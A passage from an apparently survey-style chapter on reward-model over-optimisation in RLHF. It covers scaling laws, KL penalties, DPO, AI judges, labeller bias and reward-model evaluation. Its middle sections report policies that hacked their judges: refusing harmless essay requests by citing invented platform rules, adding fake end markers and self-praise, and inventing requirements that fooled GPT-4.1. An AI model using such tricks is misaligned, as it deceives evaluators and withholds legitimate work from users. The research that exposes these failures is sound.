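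Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in a language-model experiment on single replies. At each penalty's best setting, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing one form over the other. The true reward was the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

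## Experiments in which a model stands in for human judgement

Finding the peak of a gold score takes a great many gold judgements, because researchers have to measure the score at many stages of training for every reward model they compare. Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to collect these judgements from people, so they used a model instead. Later researchers measuring over-optimisation have often copied this design.

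A large model with fixed parameters labels pairs of answers. Researchers train smaller reward models on those labels, then train a policy against one of the smaller models. At intervals, the large model gives the policy's answers a gold score, which is not used to train the policy. Apart from this scoring, the procedure is the same as RLAIF with a reward model. Because the large model's verdicts are treated as the truth, the experiments measure only the smaller model's error in fitting them.

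### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models throughout. Their gold standard was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they either trained it with PPO or left it unchanged and applied best-of-n. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

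Results for a single prompt can be erratic. In one example, a reward model with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. Their gold scores were 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, so the pothole answer scored higher than the correct one, "A sponge". The gold model can be wrong, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

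Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gold score is then close to

- d(α − γd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − γ ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and γ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Broadly, α describes the early rise and γ describes how strongly the curve later bends down. Gao and colleagues write β instead of γ, but here β already stands for the penalty on drift. They found both formulas by trying several forms, and they note that the second probably fails near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

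The peaks are found by setting each slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2γd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ), where the KL divergence is α²/(4γ²). The gold score at the peak is α²/(4γ). One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the maximum score as α/(2γ), which is the value of d at the peak. The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/γ, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

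For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − γ − γ ln d. The peak is at d = e^(α/γ − 1), where the gold score is γd. The score returns to its starting value when d is e times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The decline under reinforcement learning is therefore the more gradual of the two, relative to the position of each peak.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

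Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. The standard expression for the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives

- n = 1,000: 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.9 nats, so d = 2.43
- n = 60,000: 11.002 − 1.000 = 10.0 nats, so d = 3.16.

Sixty times as many draws increase d by only 30%. The formula predicted the gold scores in this new range well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data.

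For example, with α = 1 and γ = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when n is about 147. It is still 0.95 at n = 1,000 and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Best-of-n can go far past its peak before the gold score drops much, because each further step along the curve requires many more draws.

The KL figures are upper limits. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the standard expression can exceed the true divergence. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one, the best-of-n policy can at most give that answer every time. Its divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the expression grows without limit as n increases.

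The expression is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in a batch. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, the error is therefore below 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above one in 100 million. Paragraph-length answers will usually meet this condition, but a two-word answer to a riddle will not. The correction moves Gao and colleagues' points horizontally, most of all at n = 60,000, and does not change their gold scores.

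### Larger reward models, more labels, larger policies

Larger reward models did better. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, both constants in the best-of-n curve changed smoothly with the logarithm of reward-model size. In the reinforcement-learning curve, α could stay the same for every size, and only γ fell as the reward model grew. A lower γ makes the gold score peak later and higher.

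Small changes in γ have a large effect because γ appears in an exponent. If α/γ is 3, again an invented figure, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 55 nats. Reducing γ by a tenth moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the peak score by about a quarter. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in γ as improved robustness to answers unlike those in the training data.

The number of comparisons had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and optimising against them raised the gold score little. Above that, more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.

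They also checked whether small datasets fail only because they provide fewer training steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss on unseen pairs to 0.686, and four passes reduced it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655. Repeating old comparisons was therefore no substitute for adding new ones. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues later provided one for the peak with their square-root-of-a-logarithm law.

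Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. It did not find the reward model's errors sooner, although its greater capability could plausibly have helped it do so. This is weak evidence about larger policies, because the experiment covered only two sizes, both small by current standards.

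The reinforcement-learning curve also gives a prediction about fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds, labels new answers before each round and retrains the reward model on them. Each round covers a distance of d/k. If α and γ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k × (d/k) × [α − γ ln(d/k)] = d(α − γ ln d + γ ln k).

At the same total distance, the gain of k rounds over a single round is γd ln k. The formula also puts the peak k times as far out and k times as high. That growth cannot continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become short, but they did not run the experiment. With AI labels, every round would also carry the same labeller error.

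### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning reaches a given gold score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n does, and its gold score also starts to decline at a much higher divergence. Best-of-n only selects among answers sampled from the initial policy, and its divergence grows with ln n. PPO updates the policy in steps, each starting from the previous version, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

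A policy can change its phrasing in ways that increase its KL divergence from the initial policy without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can affect the rewards while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, although it works well for comparing runs of the same method. For example, a limit of 10 nats is extreme for best-of-n but may be ordinary for PPO.

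Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score. At first PPO needs a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to achieve the same gold score, but it eventually reaches a higher peak. On this evidence, PPO can give a better result if the developer stops optimising near that peak.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their experiments. When they varied it, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Penalised runs converged sooner, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. At any given divergence, they also had a higher proxy score than unpenalised runs but the same gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

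They caution that they had seen signs that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm), and that they had mostly used defaults. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slows the drift from the initial policy. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, because a developer without gold scores cannot see where they peak, and halting the run somewhere near that point prevents most of the damage. This also fits the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which unpenalised training ended far below the reference policy and penalised training ended slightly above it. In the settings Gao and colleagues tested, however, a policy trained with a penalty did not give better answers than an unpenalised policy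 that had moved equally far from its starting point.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe that the penalty slows training and that some recent recipes omit it when a fixed rule checks the answer, as in mathematics. They warn that omitting it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

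### The same shape without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar over-optimisation curves for DPO, even though it trains no separate reward model. They used DPO and two related methods, at seven penalty strengths, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. As the permitted KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, it often peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data.

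Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data do not show which of the two is better. The smallest model over-optimised soonest.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons do not cover. Suppose A beats B in one comparison and loses to it in another, and the reference policy gives both equally often. Any policy that keeps A and B equally likely then minimises DPO's loss, including one that almost always gives a third answer, C, which appears in no comparison. The judge, GPT-4, did not supply the training labels, so Rafailov and colleagues' curves can include differences between the labeller and the judge as well as fitting error, unlike those of Gao and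 colleagues.

### Judges that reason before they score

Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that their laws might break down for models that could. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with much stronger models and observed such manipulation. (This is a different group from the Liu, Shi and Sun who wrote the survey of RLHF.)

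Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It read an instruction and one answer, and gave the answer a mark from 0 to 9. The instructions came from a public collection called Tulu 3, and other language models had written the answers. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these marks to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in two versions:

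- Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to give the mark immediately.
- Reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its mark. A round of reinforcement learning followed, which mainly cured them of rambling or malformed output.

They then used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted average score, as in direct-RLAIF. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

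Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their gold scores rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as larger reward models had in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

A KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation either. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Each time, the gold score lost its early gains and collapsed in much the same way. A large enough penalty would prevent the decline, but only by keeping the policy from learning.

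Policies trained against the two larger reasoning judges also approached full marks from their own judges, but their gold scores rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score still declined, though later and less severely. Measured by the gold score, as the design intended, the two larger judges appeared to prevent over-optimisation.

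### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Given a harmless request for a short essay on personal habits, it refused and cited a platform rule against such essays, which it had invented to match the request. It then marked its reply as finished and added a passage, written as though by someone else, that praised the refusal as correct. They found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected.

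The gold judge gave the refused essay a 9. In its reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that a refusal was therefore right, and reported no adversarial content. Its instructions already included a warning to look for answers crafted to win high marks and rate them as very poor, which Liu and colleagues had added after seeing similar tricks in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this trick, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

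They also tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. It has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on programming and mathematics. The table shows win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer style. "Pairwise judge" refers to another run, in which an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared answers in pairs.

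| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 78.6 | 60.6 |

A small model that refused reasonable requests thus ranked above Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. The refusals were less effective on the hard prompts, where its score was much lower. The policy trained with pairwise comparisons found a more general trick. It surrounded its response with false signs that the text had ended, repeated praise for itself, and invented requirements that the response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and mark the competing response down for missing them. Without the adjustment for style, this policy won 99.2% of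 the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts.

These results come from one base policy. The two Qwen policies did much worse on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting models explain the difference. GPT-4.1 is also not fully independent of the gold judge, because the same company built both. Still, the policy never trained against either of them. After training against a judge with 4 billion parameters, it produced outputs that both of these much stronger models favoured.

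### Similar agreement, different policies

A developer choosing a judge would normally look first at how well it agrees with the labeller. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 marked answers with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 100 (on the scale used here) for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It ranked their judges in an order that had little to do with what happened in training:

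| Judge | How it learned | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, brief reasoning | Copied brief reasoning | 79.9 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacked |
| 4B, reasoning | Copied full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacked |
| 8B, medium reasoning | Copied medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with brief reasoning, worse than with full |
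| 14B, no reasoning | Copied marks | 87.8 | Hacked |
| 8B, reasoning | Copied full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking guides | Copied marks | 89.7 | Hacked |

The closest comparison is between the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges. Their agreement with the gold judge was 85.9 and 85.1, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. One had copied the gold judge's reasoning before its reinforcement learning, and policies trained against it reached high gold scores. The other had only been rewarded for giving the right mark and had to develop its own reasoning. Policies trained against that judge learned to hack it, as they did with the non-reasoning judges.

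The last row is even stronger evidence against selecting judges by how well they agree with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a marking guide for each instruction and gave these guides to a non-reasoning judge. This judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than any other in the table, but policies still exploited it.

The test answers came from ordinary language models and were meant to be helpful, so they probably included few or no fake refusals followed by self-praise. Both 4-billion-parameter judges could do well on them and still react differently to what a policy produces after 1,000 steps. The judge that had copied the reasoning apparently still resembled the gold judge on those strange answers, including in its mistakes. Of the two errors, its fitting error stayed small where it mattered, and the policy went on to exploit the other, which was the gold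 judge's own.

In the table, therefore, "hacked" means that the gold judge gave the final answers low scores, and "rose to a high level" means that it gave them high scores. A person might well have preferred a hacked policy, stopped at its peak, to the one that refused to write essays, but we can't tell from the gold scores.

### A contrary result in creative writing

Reasoning judges do not always do better, even by the gold judge's standard. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it was correct on 79% of unseen pairs. It labelled about 22,000 pairs for smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which gave a verdict at once while others reasoned first.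 The researchers then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of the policy's own stories at every step.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered at once. But in seven of the eight settings where Raychev and colleagues trained policies against both kinds, the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight settings. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

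Even within a single judge's training, higher accuracy could lead to a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of one reasoning judge during training. The version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than the final version, which agreed on 82.3%.

The two experiments differ in a way that may explain why this result seems to contradict Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had copied the reasoning of a gold judge that reasons. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives verdicts without reasoning, and their reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. In both experiments, the judges that worked the same way as the gold judge produced the policies it rated highest. Raychev and colleagues raise, but did not test, the related possibility that their gold judge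 and non-reasoning judges share preferences inherited from the models they were trained from. Their reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Some results on size and regularisation also depart from the earlier pattern. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy had 14 billion parameters, so a judge much larger than the policy helped. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size, but they measured progress by KL divergence, which may increase more per step for a larger policy.

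Weaker regularisation led to higher gold ratings. Reducing β, which in DPO corresponds to the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. According to smoothed records, these policies had moved less than 1 nat from their starting point, so they were probably still on the rising side of the curve, where any restraint lowers quality. Liu and colleagues' runs had gone far past the peak. If a KL penalty only determines where on the curve a run ends, it would look harmful in the DPO experiment and ineffective in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

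Raychev and colleagues also found that, in one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this pattern, but a person reading a dozen in a row would almost certainly notice it. They then had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best policies in two settings, with 40 pairs per setting. Based on the gold judge's ratings, the policies trained by judges that answer at once should have won about 69% of the pairs in one setting and 82% in the other, but they won 43% and 63%. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that part of the advantage existed only in the gold judge's ratings.

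### What the gold score cannot register

Gao and colleagues' curves show that a reward model's fitting error alone can make a policy worse, and that larger reward models and more comparisons delay the decline.

Gao and colleagues name the absence of labeller error as the main limitation of their work. It was probably a minor one in their experiments, because their policies exploited the reward model's errors long before they could have found the gold model's. Liu and colleagues showed that when a better judge removes the errors that policies exploit first, the gold curve can have no peak, and it looks the same whether a policy has learned to help or to deceive its labeller. Scores on 1,000 test prompts and a benchmark of 750 more indicated success, and the failure was discovered only when people read about a hundred answers.

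## Measurements of AI labels and reward models before any policy training

Most of those experiments excluded labeller error by design, and measuring it requires human judgements. The rate at which people agree with each other shows how often an AI can reasonably be expected to agree with them.

### Agreement rates

Several recent studies collected both figures to check a judge intended for another purpose. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the task was to decide whether a reply broke a given rule in a marking guide. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), raters placed each answer on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. The task in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) was to choose the more persuasive of two arguments, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared pairs of dialogues about dementia care. Kappa in the table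 measures agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | AI with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 80% with one rater, 62% with the other | 56% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72% with the majority vote | 56% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 81.3% with the majority vote (kappa 0.64) | kappa 0.52 |

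On the marking guide and the human-rights scale, where one judge is compared with one person, the AI agreed with people about as well as a second person did, or better. The persuasion figures overstate the AI's lead because the AI was compared with a majority vote, which is less erratic than one person's choice. Suppose opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair of arguments and each majority comes from three votes. If two people agree 56% of the time, each picks the more popular argument 67% of the time. One more such person would match the majority on 59% of pairs. A judge that always picked the more popular argument would match it on 75%, so the AI's 72% is close to the best possible score under these assumptions.

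Other tasks gave much worse results. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI preferences with those of three experts on each of 100 samples. Claude 4 Sonnet matched the expert majority half the time, which is no better than guessing, and a vote among three AI judges matched it 69% of the time. The judges were also stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89–98% of the experts' findings that an answer had failed a requirement, but with only 22–49% of the findings that it had met one.

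Disagreement among human raters does not always explain a low score for AI labels or a reward model. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967.

The largest comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o, the best single judge, agreed with 67.7% of the votes, excluding ties. Combining several judges raised agreement only to 68.6%, either because the judges tend to be wrong about the same pairs or because the voters' own inconsistency limits how much any judge can agree with them.

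A judge's agreement rate depends on its prompt as well as on the model. On other pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude 3.5 picked the correct one 68% of the time with one standard prompt and 59% with another.

### Preferences for form over substance

Two labellers with the same agreement rate can make very different errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five features that might mislead a model: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority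 on 39.4% of pairs.

**Length.** The models preferred the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Longer answers are not reliably more correct. On Frick and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect answers, choosing by length alone gave the correct answer 46% of the time, and only 31% in programming.

**Formatting.** The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people mostly did too. The models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, so most of the preference for lists is not labeller error.

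For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. One possible reason for the preference for vague answers is that labellers penalise broad statements less because they are harder to prove wrong.

**Flattery.** The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did but disagreed with them on about 40% of individual pairs, so a labeller can favour flattery about as often as people do and still favour it in the wrong cases.

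**Position in the prompt.** When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest AI labeller chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so for 56%. A standard reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot learn to favour a position. Randomising the order turns position bias into noise in the labels. If developers always list one model's answers first, the bias becomes a preference for that model's style. Human raters may also be sensitive to order, and randomising has the same effect on their labels.

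**Confident tone.** *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on legal and compliance questions. Two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the pairs. In one set, GPT-5-mini removed caveats that the answer needed. Eight public reward models preferred the sound answer in 21% to 77% of these pairs. Two models with 3 billion parameters scored 21% and 76%, so size does not explain the difference. Lawyers set the standard, and people without legal training might also have preferred the more confident answer.

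Reward models can exaggerate the preferences in their training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train all four of their reward models. They describe the labels as human, although developers built parts of that collection with language models. The labels favoured the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one answer contained it, and the answer with a list in 65.5% of pairs where only one had a list. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

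Part of this increase comes from counting which answer wins and ignoring the margin. If two answers differ only in jargon, even a tiny reward for jargon decides the pair every time. But a policy can still exploit a small margin. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference of 54.4% corresponds to a reward lead of 0.18. With β = 0.1, the best KL-penalised policy would turn an even split between two otherwise equal answers into 85% for the one with jargon. For lists, the lead is 0.64 and the share rises to 99.8%. A reward model that only inherits a bias from its labels can therefore produce a policy with a much stronger bias. The same calculation applies to AI labels. If a labeller prefers flattery 80% of the time, the lead is 1.39, and the policy would almost always flatter.

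### Text from related models

AI judges also tend to prefer their own writing, an error known as self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a less direct version, where a judge prefers the writing of a "student" model that learned from the judge or a related model.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. Each pair of teachers then judged their two students against each other on public test questions. A student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges has an average of 50%, so its score is 20%. The final score for each pair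 of teachers is the average of their two students' scores.

The score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini taught and judged two copies of Mistral-7B, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Because the score measures only differences between judges, it would be zero if both overrated the same student equally, so the second result does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were impartial.

The researchers then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

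| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers written by a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers from a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to RLAIF, because the teacher only labelled pairs of answers and the student trained on those labels with DPO. The student picked up some of the teacher's taste from the labels, but much less than it did from full answers. The experiment does not show how much the student would pick up if reinforcement learning optimised the policy against those labels for longer.

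People do not seem to share GPT-4's preference for its student models. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which people had compared an answer by one of these students with an answer by another model. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. They also compared a public leaderboard judged by a GPT-4 model with one based on human votes. The GPT-4 model ranked itself one place higher than people did, and ranked three student models an average of 1.33 places higher. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that leakage can matter as much as self-preference.

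The judges apparently favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify these answers, they did at best slightly better than chance. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and grew steadily with the proportion of training data that came from the teacher.

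### Noise and shared bias

More labels help with random labelling errors but not with consistent bias. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward learning as logistic regression, in which the model estimates how much each feature of an answer raises its chance of being chosen. Suppose people are indifferent between two equally good answers, one of which uses a list, so the list should add nothing to the reward. A noisy labeller picks between them at random, while a biased labeller picks the list 60% of the time.

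With 100 comparisons from the noisy labeller, the estimated lead is typically off by about 0.20 in either direction. At β = 0.1, an error of that size would make the policy use one format 88% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is 0.02 and the policy would use one format 55% of the time. With a million, the split is almost even. The biased labeller's estimates become more precise at the same rate, but they converge to a lead of 0.41, so the policy uses the list 98% of the time whether there are 10,000 comparisons or a billion.

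Random labelling mistakes shrink the reward gap between answers, and more data does not restore it. If a labeller reverses a fifth of its choices at random, a 90% preference appears as 74%, and the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. The order of the answers stays the same, so more data still helps the reward model rank them correctly, but bias can change the order, and more data does not correct that.

In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7% of individual human votes, but when Frick and colleagues used its choices to rank the 20 models, the result had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from human votes. Many individual disagreements cancelled out because they did not consistently favour the same models.

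### Whether test scores predict the result of training

Frick and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on such data predicts how well a reward model works in training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they built a preference dataset by pairing the answer the model ranked highest with one drawn at random from the rest. They then trained a separate policy on each dataset with DPO and deployed the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes comparing these policies and three ordinary Llama models.

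The best policy scored 1,216 on the site's rating scale, and the original Llama model scored 1,178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of these had learned from the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. Accuracy in ranking the 20 models, where GPT-4o did so well, barely predicted the ratings, and RewardBench, then the most widely used test of reward models, correlated negatively with them. All of these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only nine policies. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 in the table below is 0.2 to 0.95.

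Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a test to predict over-optimisation. (This is a different group from the Kim, Bae and colleagues who ranked answers by model size.) Kim, Kang and colleagues used 14 public reward models for best-of-n on mathematics problems, with n up to 1,024. For each model, they measured the area between the proxy and gold curves relative to the area under the gold curve, with the proportion of correct answers as the gold score. This ratio shows how far the two scores diverge, and it can be large even if the gold score never falls.

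They then compared 16 ways of building a test. RewardBench-style pairs, which match a correct human solution with an incorrect one from an early version of GPT-4, predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model's bias toward longer or shorter solutions could determine its choice in many pairs. Rewriting the human solutions in a machine's style and taking the incorrect ones from various models raised r², the share of variation explained, from 0.03 to 0.82. The variety of incorrect solutions mattered more than their number. Three incorrect solutions from different models gave an r² of 0.92, while three versions of one incorrect solution in different styles gave 0.21.

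However, the tests that tracked this divergence most closely were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test had an r² of nearly 0.9 for divergence but 0.74 for PPO results, while another had an r² above 0.83 for PPO results.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. According to the paper's conference slides, equally accurate reward models can over-optimise differently, which Liu, Yu and colleagues later saw with their judges. The slides also report that adding answers to the same prompts improves a reward-model test more than adding prompts does.

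RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, and most of its questions require a reward model to pick one good answer out of four. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that its scores predicted best-of-16 results well across 113 reward models. In 17 PPO runs, the scores helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they derived from a different starting model than the policy.

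### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

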